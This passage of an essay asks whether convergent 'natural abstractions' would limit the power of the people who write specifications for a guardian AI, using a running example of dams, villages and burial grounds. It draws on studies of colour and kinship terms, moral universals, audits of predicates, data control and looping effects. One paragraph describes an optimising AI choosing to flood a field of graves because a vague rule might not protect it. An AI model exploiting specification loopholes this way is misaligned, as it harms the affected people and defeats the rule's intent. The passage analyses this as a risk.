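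Chemistry is a partial exception. Models that take in small molecules as strings of symbols, as graphs or as atoms in three dimensions learn similar representations, and these become more similar as the models improve. This is encouraging for the stronger hypothesis because molecules are far from the human scale. However, chemists chose the molecules, the measurements and the ways of writing them down, so the similarity may partly reflect human choices.

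A better test would use learners that share neither human data nor a human scale of observation. One system might record ground vibrations in a valley every thousandth of a second, while another received radar measurements of the same valley once a month for thirty years. Neither would see photographs framed by people or read any text, but both would need to observe some of the same things. Researchers could then check whether each system had formed a given concept, whether they could translate it from one system to the other, and whether the translation still worked on cases that an optimiser had picked to break it. Some human choices would remain, because people would still have to build and place the sensors. Both systems would probably discover the level of a reservoir in the valley, but it is much harder to predict whether either would discover a village or the burial ground beside it.

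## Which concepts human languages and cultures share

Nobody has yet compared AI systems that share neither human data nor a human scale of observation, but researchers have compared hundreds of human communities, some of which had little contact with one another. These comparisons are weak evidence about learners in general, because people everywhere have similar eyes, bodies and lifespans. A specification would also bind these communities, so it matters whether they share its concepts. They mostly agree on the rough layout of a subject such as colour or family, and on many clear examples, but they divide it up differently.

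### Animals and colours

The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued in *Ethnobiological Classification* (1992) that traditional societies classify plants and animals in a shallow hierarchy, and that the groups people name most readily often match biologists' species or genera. The anthropologist Scott Atran argued that people also expect members of such a group to share an underlying nature, which lets them guess at features they haven't seen. Boyd's account of kinds would predict this, since common descent gives members of a species many shared features.

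Broader animal groups vary more, as Dupré's example of whales suggests. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) finds that a series of theoretically efficient naming systems reproduces parts of the order in which languages tend to gain broad animal terms.

The idea of efficiency here comes from research on colour. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrial societies named 330 coloured chips, with about 24 speakers per language according to *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns*. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, added American English and asked how well each language balances simplicity against precision. They scored a system of colour words by

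$$I(M;W) - \beta\, I(Y;W)$$

where $M$ is the speaker's slightly fuzzy impression of a colour, $W$ is the word and $Y$ is the particular colour. The first term measures complexity, or how much information the words carry about the speaker's impressions. The second measures how much they tell a listener about the colour. A lower score is better, and $\beta$ sets how much precision is worth. If $\beta$ is 1 or less, the best system has one word for every colour, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, every chip gets its own word. In between, the best systems form a curve, with more categories appearing as $\beta$ rises.

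All the languages lay close to this curve. When Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the model on languages they had held back, the average distance from the optimum was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting colour words. Small changes in $\beta$ also reproduced much of the variation between languages. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) replicated the model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*.

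*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes the efficiency of human colour-naming systems to generations of people learning words from one another and using them to communicate. The process may not require people. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained neural networks to play a game in which one network names a colour and another picks it out. The networks' naming systems balanced simplicity and precision in a very similar way to human languages, provided the networks had to communicate in separate symbols, like words.

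This is some support for premise 1, but researchers often build human vision into such experiments. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (2025), the artificial agents receive colours as coordinates in a space where distance approximates how different two colours look to people, and Zaslavsky and colleagues use the same space. A learner with a bee's eyes would see different similarities between colours, and could be just as efficient with quite different categories.

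### Kinship and the list of good systems

Family terms depend much less on eyesight. In 2012, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier studied records of how speakers of 487 languages name 56 relatives in two family trees that run from grandparents to grandchildren. They measured complexity by the smallest number of rules needed to define all the terms from basic relations and features such as "parent" and "female". English needs 15 rules, and Northern Paiute, an indigenous language of the western United States, needs 24. In Northern Paiute, a woman and her mother's mother call each other by the same word. Northern Paiute's system is more complex than the English one but also more informative, so neither is better on both measures.

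Kemp and Regier measured precision by what a word leaves out. If $p_i$ is the probability that a speaker needs to mention relative $i$, the information still missing after the speaker uses the right term is

$$c_i = -\log_2 \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{same term}} p_j}$$

The example of four grandparents shows that this narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Suppose each grandparent is equally likely to be mentioned, and the language already has words for "mother" and "father".

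| Terms for grandparents | Rules needed | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| One term for all four | 1 | 2 bits |
| Grandmothers; grandfathers | 2 | 1 bit |
| Mother's parents; father's parents | 2 | 1 bit |
| Mother's mother and father's father; mother's father and father's mother | More than 2 | 1 bit |
| A separate term for each | 4 | None |

The fourth system is a poor one because it takes more rules than the second or third and is no more precise. The other four are defensible because no system in the table improves on any of them in precision or number of rules without being worse in the other. The second and third take the same number of rules and are equally precise, although they divide the same people in different ways.

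Real languages show the same pattern on a larger scale. The 487 languages had 410 different systems, and the most common system occurred in only six languages. Most of the 410 lay near the best available trade-off. They are a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{55}$ possible systems, so the trade-off excludes nearly all possibilities, but it does not single out one natural way to describe a family.

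Kemp and Regier used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, then applied the estimates to every language. They acknowledged that customs of marriage and residence also affect kinship terms. Levinson (2012), commenting on their study, adds that societies inherit terms from earlier cultures. Efficiency therefore explains why bad systems are rare, and history and local needs help to explain which good system a community has. *On the Optimality of Discrete Object Naming* (November 2025) cites similar evidence for kinship, colour and object names.

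### Words that translate imperfectly

Dictionaries can make languages look more alike than they are. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) compared how people use the words for 1,010 everyday meanings in Wikipedia across 41 languages. For each word in one language, they found the 100 words with the most similar patterns of use, translated them, and checked whether the translations had the same relationships in the other language. In English, for example, "beautiful" and "colourful" have a similarity of 0.55, but the French equivalents score only 0.22.

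Words for numbers, units of time and close relatives matched best, with average scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" only 0.12. For comparison, words scored 0.53 on average when Thompson and colleagues compared two collections of English text. Words for concrete things matched no better than words for abstract ones. Languages matched better when their speakers had similar cultures, even after allowing for geography and shared history.

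Two languages can get a low score for "feather" even if their speakers agree about which objects are feathers, because the word might come up mostly in connection with hats in one language and hunting in the other. The scores also correlated only moderately with people's ratings of how well words translate (0.33 for 201 Dutch and English pairs). On the other hand, Thompson and colleagues chose meanings that should be easy to translate, so their sample leaves out many of the concepts that some cultures lack.

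*Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) studied 35 languages. Unlike Thompson and colleagues, it found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. The languages were also more alike in how words relate within a subject than in how subjects relate to each other. This resembles Gröger and colleagues' finding that AI models are more alike in their near neighbours than in their overall geometry. In both language studies, languages from more distant cultures differed more in meaning.

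Emotion words are another mixed case. In 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues examined which emotions share a word in 2,474 languages. Persian has a word that covers grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that covers grief and anxiety. These patterns varied between language families, but all the families distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they arouse the body. Shared words are a rough guide to meaning, though. Thompson and colleagues found that a measure based on shared words predicted human ratings of translations much less well than their own measure did. Someone writing a specification could be fairly confident that everyone has a concept of unpleasant feeling, but less confident that everyone separates grief from other distress in the same way.

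### The moral standing of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for shared moral judgements in descriptions of 60 societies around the world. They tested seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting other people's property. In 3,460 paragraphs by ethnographers and other observers, they found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid.

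The result is less decisive than the figure of 961 out of 962 suggests. Under the coding rules, a paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as evidence of approval. Curry and Mullins did the first round of coding themselves. Before discussion, an independent coder agreed with them only moderately overall and poorly on dividing disputed goods. The records also had gaps. Approval of respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and approval of helping relatives in 78%, but approval of dividing disputed goods appeared in only 15%. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that databases of this kind suffer from missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding. Still, if many societies had condemned helping relatives, Curry and colleagues would probably have found at least one.

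Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies with a program that counts moral words, and again found most of the seven values in most societies. The replication is weak because the two studies share an author and the program detects values too readily. It detected fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, compared with 15% for human coders.

Its examples are more informative than its totals. According to one account, Bedouin regarded stealing an enemy's cattle as an exploit, not robbery. Another describes Pashtun adults encouraging children to steal from other houses, as a sign of self-reliance. Both societies may well value property but disagree with outsiders about whose property counts and when.

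Curry and colleagues also had the impression that societies rank the same values differently, with some putting family before the group and others doing the reverse. The label "property" also covered different rules about whether women, children or chiefs could own things, and whether people could own land or other people. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives the example of Antigone, who had to choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. Two societies could share every value in that story and still disagree about what she should have done.

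The seven values may also leave out part of morality. In another comment on the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that any culture is indifferent to what happens to a loved one's corpse. Curry and colleagues reply that rules about corpses can serve cooperation by preventing disease. That would explain a rule against burying people beside a well, but it gives little reason to protect a graveyard whose dead can no longer infect anyone. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust and purity.

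People may not judge such matters by degree, either. *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans* repeated an American experiment with city-dwellers in five African countries. As in the United States, severity affected people's judgements of harm more than their judgements of impurity, although the difference was smaller. If people think of flooded graves as they think of impurity, flooding one grave may seem nearly as bad as flooding ten, and a threshold on the number of graves would represent their view badly. (Whether goodness itself is a natural abstraction is a further question, which surveys of approval can't answer.)

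### Shared cores and disputed borders

This evidence gives a reason to reject some ontologies as too small for a specification meant to bind everyone. The narrow ontology for the dam included property but not kinship. Kinship terms are among the words whose meanings match best across languages, and the societies that Curry and colleagues studied widely approved of helping relatives. An author who left family ties out of a model of the valley could hardly defend the omission by calling them a local peculiarity. This applies even if kinship is only a convergent abstraction, because the people whom the specification binds would still have the concept.

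Choosing between several good systems is harder. Suppose a rule for resettling the village requires every child to live within walking distance of its father. In some languages, the word for a father also covers his brothers, so a plan that houses a child near its father's brother but far from its father would satisfy the rule in those languages and break it in English. The author could avoid favouring either meaning by recording the basic relations, such as parenthood and sex, from which Kemp and Regier defined all the terms. People need systems simple enough to learn and remember, whereas a guardian AI can easily store finer distinctions. A finer vocabulary would let the author state both rules, but someone must still decide which one to adopt and whether an adoptive father counts.

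Even within one language, people who agree about typical cases can disagree about borderline ones. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that Hadza speakers in Tanzania gave each coloured tile about eight different names on average. Yet when one speaker gave several tiles the same name, 74% of these groups fell entirely within a single colour category found in other languages. *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023) points out that English speakers vary too. The model of colour naming suggests that this variation can be efficient, because sharper boundaries would make the words more complex and might improve communication very little.

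A guardian AI can't leave the boundary of "burial ground" vague when it has to approve or block a plan. Suppose everyone agrees that a walled churchyard is a burial ground, but nine in ten people in the valley and only three in ten in the capital would say the same of a field with three unmarked graves. A rule that followed majority usage would protect the field if its author surveyed the valley, but probably not if the author surveyed the whole country. An AI system looking for the cheapest plan would have a reason to choose the field over the churchyard, because the rule might not protect the field.

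Self-interest can widen such disagreements. Robert Kurzban and Kristopher Smith, also commenting on the study by Curry and colleagues, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another for a shared reward. The player who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to the work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. If the dam's specification required "fair compensation", large landowners and tenants could all sincerely accept the rule, but when the payments were calculated, the landowners would probably want payment in proportion to the land they lost, while the tenants would want an equal sum for each household.

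## How much power convergence would take from a specification's authors

Landowners and tenants disagree about what "fair compensation" means, and the dam's specification can use only one definition, so its author has to choose. According to premise 3, the author would have less of this power if the choice of ontology were less arbitrary. The premise is plausible when an author favours somebody by drawing a predicate's boundary in a strange place, but less so when the author does it by picking an ordinary concept or limit. And if learners agree only because they learned from the same data, some of the author's power may pass to the people who supply the data.

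### An audit by independent learners

The best case for premise 3 is that convergence would let outsiders check a specification independently. If diverse learners find the same concepts, anyone with enough data and computing power can train a learner and look for the author's predicates in it. Wentworth and Lorell have a related use in mind when they ask how scientists could rigorously justify their choice of concepts, for instance in the factor models that psychologists use.

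Suppose a guardian AI oversees all the dams on a river, and its specification requires every "large dam" to release enough water to keep the river above a set flow. The author defines a large dam as a barrier more than 15 metres high that its builders finished after 1990. A friend of the author owns a 30-metre dam from 1988, so the rule would let the friend hold back any amount of water. An outside auditor could proceed like this:

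1. The author publishes the predicate as a program that anyone can run on any barrier.
2. The auditor collects observations of the river without using the author's labels, such as gauge readings above and below each barrier. Before training anything, the auditor decides how to divide the data and how much error to accept.
3. The auditor trains several learners of different designs and keeps those that predict the river about as well as the guardian AI's world model does.
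4. The auditor looks for the predicate in each learner.
5. The auditor lists every barrier on which the predicate and the learners' nearest concept disagree, and finds out who owns it.
6. The author changes the definition or explains the disagreements in public.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth step. A powerful enough classifier can extract almost any predicate from a trained network, provided the network has kept the relevant information. The number of examples the classifier needs is therefore a better test of whether a predicate is natural than whether it can be extracted at all. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the word. If a learner already has the concept of a large dam, a dozen labelled barriers might be enough to identify it. The exemption for older dams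 should take many more, because a dam's effect on the river doesn't depend on whether it predates 1990.

The auditor could also look for the learner's own categories without specifying them in advance. *Asking without Telling* (2020) trained classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions about the internal representations of two language models, BERT and ELMo, but made each classifier first sort the inputs into unlabelled subclasses. Some of these subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others, such as the split between large and small numbers, had no counterpart in the standard labels. The auditor would still have to decide what to call each subclass. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that researchers tend to name statistical factors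 and then treat them as real. Similarly, an auditor might label a cluster "large dams" when it actually consists of dams with turbines.

An average error is a poor guide to favouritism. Suppose the river has 200 barriers, 100 of them more than 15 metres high, and that either set of gauges reveals exactly which ones are tall but nothing about their age. If ten of the tall barriers date from before 1990, someone who sees one set of gauges has an average uncertainty about the author's predicate of

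$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, H(0.1) \approx 0.23 \text{ bits},$$

where $H(p)$ is the uncertainty about an event of probability $p$. If the friend's dam is the only old one, the figure is $\tfrac{1}{2} H(0.01) \approx 0.04$ bits. That is less than the 0.058 bits in the example of the two batches of coin flips, where the translation was a good one. So the narrower the favour, the more easily it hides within the tolerance. The fifth step corrects for this, because the list of disagreements would contain a single dam and the name of its owner.

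A predicate can also translate perfectly and still be suspect. Suppose the authorities upstream and downstream each keep a register of every dam's height and completion date. Either register then determines exactly which dams meet the author's definition, so by the theorem the suspect definition translates. The auditor therefore also has to check whether the 1990 cut-off improves any prediction about the river, which is Davis's test from the blegg factory.

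Some abuses would get through every step. An author whose friend runs the only hydroelectric dam on the river could exempt "dams that generate electricity". No learner would flag this as unusual, because it is a real category that affects the flow: operators release water when demand for power is high. Abuses can also get through when learners share incomplete records. If every learner relies on the land registry, all of them will miss the tenants, and an operator who counts only registered landowners as residents will pass.

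The audit also starts from the predicates in the specification, so it can't detect a concept that the author left out. An auditor could instead list the concepts that the learners share and ask why some are missing from the specification. Burial grounds might be on that list, but so would many concepts whose absence doesn't matter.

Even with these gaps, the audit would make it harder for a dishonest author to exploit odd definitions, which are useful partly because few people read them closely. A machine can compare a definition with thousands of cases. An honest author would benefit too, because a matching concept in a learner that someone else trained is better evidence of good faith than a promise. But the audit reduces designers' power only if the author doesn't control the auditor and somebody can act on the result.

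### The choices that perfect convergence would leave

Even a claim that all diverse learners share a concept depends on which learners count. *Reply To*, a blog post answering the complaint that there are too many natural abstractions, proposes ranking them by how much learning algorithms favour them, with each algorithm weighted by how efficiently it learns about our universe. This sensibly makes naturalness a matter of degree, but somebody has to choose the algorithms and calculate the weights. Suppose an auditor studies the valley with two systems trained on text, one on photographs and two on radar, and only the text and photograph systems find the concept "village". The concept counts as natural by majority vote, but an author who wants to leave it out could reverse the result by adding two more radar systems that also miss it.

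Similar choices determine what is observed and how the observations are grouped. A government that pays for flow gauges but not for a survey of who helps whom with the harvest makes it much harder for any learner to find the village. Even when the data stay the same, regrouping them can add the burial ground to the guaranteed vocabulary or remove it, as the four-bit example showed.

A tolerance that looks technical can be larger than the harm a rule is meant to control. Suppose an auditor accepts a definition of "resident" that disagrees with the learners about one person in 100, and the specification allows fewer than one resident in 10,000 to come to harm. The uncertainty about who counts as a resident is then a hundred times the limit on harm. In a district of 100,000, a plan that injured a few dozen people would break the rule if they counted as residents, but the accepted error is large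 enough for the definition to exclude them all.

Even if everybody agreed on the learners, the data and the tolerance, a specification's author would still have to choose among the concepts that passed. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT who specialises in machine-checked proofs, raised this objection in 2026. He argues that natural abstraction might ensure that an AI system understands the terms of a specification roughly as people do, but that it doesn't determine which of the many abstractions values should come from. Living things form layers, and each can look like the obvious place to start to those within it. Choosing the top or bottom layer doesn't help, because neither gives people what they expect when they ask for an AI system that respects human values. Evolution shaped humans, and humans now write and improve Python programs. Taking values from the original optimiser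 would put evolution in charge, and taking them from the latest product would put the programs in charge.

In the valley, the layers might be cells, people, households, villages and species of fish, and a capable learner could well have a concept for each. But nothing in the learner gives a reason to protect people rather than villages, or villages rather than people, and that choice can change a verdict, as the example of the scattered village showed.

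Chlipala adds that convergence doesn't settle who gets to specify the values. He notes that a writer 150 years ago might have thought it clear that only people of the writer's own race deserved consideration. Such a writer would have had the concept of a person and recognised that people of other races had families and could feel pain. The writer could have shared every relevant concept with a modern reader and still written a rule that excluded most of humanity.

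Authors also have a good engineering reason to leave things out. Chlipala warns that a specification with many separate concerns may force its proof to deal with every pair of them, in case they interact. Five concerns make ten pairs, and twenty make 190. An author who omits burial grounds and community ties can truthfully say that the shorter specification is easier to check and less likely to contain a mistake. Chlipala would like to keep complicated models of humans out of the top-level specification. Engineers can already do something similar with a programming language. If they prove that its implementation is correct, its rules become a detail of the proof, and nobody has to trust them separately. Treating models of humans this way might spare an author from defining "person", but somebody would still have to choose the simpler goal that is supposed to imply protection for people.

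Convergence would also leave the choice of thresholds to the specification's authors. Every learner with a concept of the reservoir's level can represent 40 metres and 44 metres equally well. The learners may all agree on a plan's probability of injuring someone, but that agreement doesn't make 1 in 10,000 a better limit than 1 in 1,000.

Convergence would not write the specification by itself, because authors would still have to make these choices. Premise 3 claims only that designers would have *less* power, and these choices do not refute that. An author who can no longer bend the boundary of "large dam" has lost an option, but the loss matters less if another option has the same effect. If there is only one hydroelectric dam, for example, a rule about hydroelectric dams would affect its owner in much the same way as a bent boundary for "large dam".

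### Control of data as control of concepts

The audit assumes that the learners are independent. If their concepts match only because they learned from similar data, whoever controls that data can influence the standard the auditor uses. Similar data is a plausible explanation of much of the agreement among current AI models.

Governments already have some of this influence. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for state-coordinated media in public training data, ran pretraining experiments and audited commercial models. They conclude that government control of the media affects what language models write. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom, although they call this cross-country result correlational. A favourable tone is different from a changed concept, but both would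 come from the training text. An auditor who trained three models on the same slanted text would find them in complete agreement.

Data about one subject can also affect a model's outlook on others. *Social Priors* (2026) finetuned one version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on documents that described the people who use AI assistants as well-meaning, and another on documents that described them as ill-meaning. Each version's stated beliefs about those users shifted as intended. On a 99-item questionnaire about the world in general, the first version rated the world as better and safer than the original model had, and the second rated it as worse and more dangerous. The study deliberately intervened on a single model, so it shows what control of data can do, but not how often anybody uses it this way.

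Older models can influence newer ones without anyone intending it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated from 5.1 million web pages that about 24% of the pages open to web crawlers in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Visokay and colleagues note that developers train new models largely on pages open to crawlers, so earlier models increasingly shape the conventions of later ones. Two models from rival companies might then agree about a concept because both learned from the same older model's output.

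People learn from these models as well, which could change the human usage that a specification's author consults. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who mix their own preferred style with that of a shared AI system, while the developer keeps updating the system on what they write. If every writer conforms to the same degree, usage settles at

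$$p_i = (1-\lambda)\, r_i + \lambda\, q, \qquad q = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

where $r_i$ is writer $i$'s preferred usage, $p_i$ is what the writer ends up with, $q$ is the system's usage, $\lambda$ is how strongly writers conform to it, and $w_j$ is the weight of writer $j$'s text in the training data.

Thejaswi and colleagues apply this to style, not meaning, but the arithmetic would be the same if people also learned from the system what their words cover. In the earlier example, nine in ten people in the valley and three in ten in the capital would call the field with three unmarked graves a burial ground. If people give the shared system three times as much weight as their own preference, then $\lambda = 0.75$.

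| Valley's share of the training text | System's usage | Valley's usage | Capital's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared system | | 90% | 30% |
| 1% | 31% | 45% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% | 53% |

If the rule follows majority usage and the valley supplies 1% of the text, a survey of the valley no longer protects the field. If the valley supplies half, even people in the capital come to regard the field as a burial ground. The specification's author does the same thing in both cases, so whoever sets the weights has the power to change the verdict. A developer who never updated the system on users' writing would have the same power more directly, because $q$ would stay wherever the developer put it. In the model, systems personalised to each writer can preserve differences between writers.

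### Whether AI is making language and ideas more uniform

The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end, about 35% of newly published sites contained text that AI had written or helped to write. These sites were closer to one another in meaning than the other sites were, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Sites were also more alike in months with more AI text, although many other things changed over the same period. But the study found no statistically significant loss of variety in style, although 83% of the American adults surveyed leaned towards believing it had happened.

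Experiments suggest that AI assistance has similar effects on the content of writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites studies in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a language model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. However, the participants chose how much to use it, and people with no firm opinion may have used it more.

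Their second test avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments, and had three language models revise them. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions. The models moved the essays much further and in a common direction, to a region of meaning that none of the human essays had occupied. They changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar.

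Published writing by people has not clearly become more uniform. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 meetings of a large human-computer interaction conference. Vocabulary grew more varied, and the use of shared phrases rose from 2021 but was back at its historical level by 2026. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) did find a loss of variety. Classifiers' scores for guessing a scientist's native language from their English fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, but most of the fall came before language models, around the time neural machine translation spread. Much may also depend on how people use AI tools. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants' ideas became more diverse when the AI system asked them questions instead of making suggestions.

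So AI systems seem to push the content of writing towards a common centre, while their effect on how people write by themselves is small or hard to separate from older trends. None of these studies measured whether people are changing where they draw the boundary of a word, which is what a specification's author most needs to know. The closest evidence comes from Abdulhai and colleagues, who compared human and AI-written reviews for a machine-learning conference and found that the AI-written ones put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on matters such as reproducibility and scalability. If reviewers adopted those priorities themselves, "a good paper" would mean something slightly different, but Abdulhai and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

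### People who change to fit a category

A specification can also produce the evidence for its own concepts by changing the people it describes. In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the looping effect. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their first patients had two or three personalities each, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the standard description, therapists encouraged patients to reveal more personalities, and by 1991 Hacking could visit a bar for people with multiple personalities. He thinks this was a real way to be a person in the 1980s but not in 1955. Bureaucracies also create loops. Schools use criteria to decide which children need special services, and those criteria then help define what it is to be autistic.

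Suppose a government instructs its guardian AI to protect a settlement from rising water as a "community" only if its households worship together. In one valley, families who had stopped going to church start again to keep their homes. In a neighbouring valley, where people helped one another with the harvest but never worshipped together, the settlement gets no protection and the households scatter when the water rises. Twenty years later an auditor trains several independent learners on the region's records, and they all converge on shared worship as an excellent marker of a community. The marker is accurate, but only because the specification changed who worshipped together and which settlements survived.

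In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Tsou (2025) says he thinks Hacking exaggerated looping effects. He accepts that people nearly always react to a diagnosis, but holds that the category needs revision only if many of them react in the same way, and strongly enough that the old criteria no longer fit. A breast cancer diagnosis, for example, changes a patient's life without changing what breast cancer is. Tsou argues that classifications that pick out biological kinds, such as Down syndrome, support reliable predictions even though the people classified react to them.

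His distinction helps sort the predicates in the dam's specification. Bodily injury should be fairly stable, and the water level doesn't change with how anyone defines it. "Community" and "resident" are much less stable, since people can move house, register or change their habits to qualify. Burial grounds are somewhere in between, because the dead can't respond to a definition but their families can. If the specification protects only walled graveyards, families will build walls, which might even be a good outcome if they can afford the stone.

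Looping also gives the people classified some influence over the category. Hacking's best-known case is homosexuality, which nineteenth-century doctors turned into a medical category and gay people later reclaimed. An author may similarly soon lose control of their definition of "community", though a guardian AI that enforces the old definition could slow the change.

### Whether being natural gives an ontology authority

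Any learner that studied human blood would probably discover blood groups, which predict very well whose blood a patient can safely receive. But it would be absurd for a dam's specification to protect only people in group O. A concept's naturalness is a reason to expect it to predict well, and it removes one reason to suspect whoever chose the concept, but it doesn't show that the concept belongs in a rule. Shared concepts do make it easier for people to foresee how a rule will apply to them, but a concept doesn't have to be natural to do this.

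Critics of classification argue that calling categories "natural" or "universal" can hide a political choice. *Do Categories Have Politics?*, by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1993), made this case against The Coordinator, an office messaging program based on the work of Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. The program required workers to label the purpose of their messages, for example as a request or a promise. Its designers described these labels as "simple, universal distinctions" that would help people become aware of what they were doing. Suchman replied that the labels gave managers a permanent record they could use to hold staff to account, and that staff already had subtle categories for their own conversations. She also asked who designers meant by "we" when they wrote that "we" can improve organisational life, and who would benefit from the improvement.

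The philosopher Sally Haslanger adds an argument that applies even when the observations are accurate. In "On Being Objective and Being Objectified" (1993), she considers men who have the power to make women submissive. An observer would record a genuine regularity in how women behave, might attribute it to women's nature, and might then arrange things to suit that supposed nature. For the same reason, agreement among learners can't show that a category is free of the effects of power. If tenants have never been allowed to take part in negotiations about the river, every learner trained on the records will find that the parties to a negotiation are landowners. Säljö and Hjörne, drawing on work by Bowker and Star, describe how categories that people may once have disputed come to look self-evident.

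In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) replied to Suchman that large organisations can't coordinate without shared categories. He recalls that his grandfather ran a small business by paying for goods from his pocket and putting the takings back in it. Once the business grew and the tax authorities wanted records, his grandfather needed regular accounts. If every firm invented its own bookkeeping, no two could settle a deal. Standard categories may feel like discipline, but Winograd thinks they allow kinds of cooperation that could not exist otherwise.

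This is a good defence of standard categories, but it gives little reason to call them natural. Bookkeeping works because everyone uses the same conventions, and it would work just as well if nobody thought double entry was part of the structure of the world. Winograd more or less accepts this, since he claims only that his theory of conversation is valid, not that it is the only valid one. He also grants that people can represent a situation successfully only if those who live in it take part, and that The Coordinator was better at managing engineering changes in a factory than at organising researchers. Suchman (1995) restated her premise in *Speech Acts and Voices* that people who design such systems are designing organisational life.

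Suchman cites field reports that office workers used the parts of The Coordinator that suited them and ignored the rest. The stakes would be higher with a guardian AI, because if it approved flooding a valley below a dam, the people living there couldn't ignore the decision.

Defenders of natural abstractions can best answer Suchman's objection by arguing that a testable claim is easier to contest than a bare decision. If an author says only "we decided that a large dam is one finished after 1990", an opponent can complain but has nothing to refute. If the author says that diverse learners find this category in the river's behaviour, the opponent can train another learner, divide the data differently or check who owns the exceptions. On this view, the objection is a reason to demand testable claims, because an author who makes one has to state what would count against the definition.

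This reply works if the claim comes with its details, including the learners, the data, how the auditor divided them and how much error was acceptable. Saying only that an ontology is natural is worse than admitting it was a decision, because it suggests that there is nobody to argue with. The reply also covers only where a concept's boundary lies. An author could agree that burial grounds are a natural category and still say that they should not restrict the height of a reservoir. People would have to argue about that, because no experiment on learners could refute it.

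Contesting a claim also costs money. A company that trains large models could easily check a predicate, but a village of 1,000 people probably couldn't. The test would be useful to the villagers only if a public body ran it at their request, with learners and records that neither the author nor the dam's operator had chosen.

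## Whether moral concepts are among the convergent ones

Suppose a public body does pay for the villagers' test, and the independent learners turn out to share a concept of wrongdoing as well as the concepts of a river and a dam. The specification could then forbid the operator from wronging anybody. Nobody would have to decide whether burial grounds need their own clause, because a guardian AI with the concept could work out whether flooding one was wrong. Premise 4, which says that the shared abstractions can express what deserves protection, would be easy to defend.

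### Values and the things people value

Optimism about shared moral concepts can mean three things. It can mean that the things people value, such as health, children and clean rivers, are natural abstractions. It can mean that goodness itself is a natural abstraction, so that very different learners would arrive at the same concept of it. Or it can mean that a system with the concept of goodness will act on it. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the other two.

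Wentworth once gave a roughly 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about, and later raised it to at least 85%. He was much less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ so much between distant cultures. The surveys of moral judgements are consistent with this distinction, since societies that all value family and property seem to rank them differently.

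Defenders of shared values sometimes point out that people could not even argue about liberty unless they had the same concept of it, which is true but only supports the claim about the things people value. In the dam example, a learner could have the concepts of a village, a grave and cheap electricity without any view on how much electricity would justify flooding a grave. Even if it could predict exactly which plans the villagers would condemn, its concept of what they condemn would be the same as a concept of what is wrong only if the villagers were never mistaken.

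### Dalrymple and Alfour on whether models have found the Good

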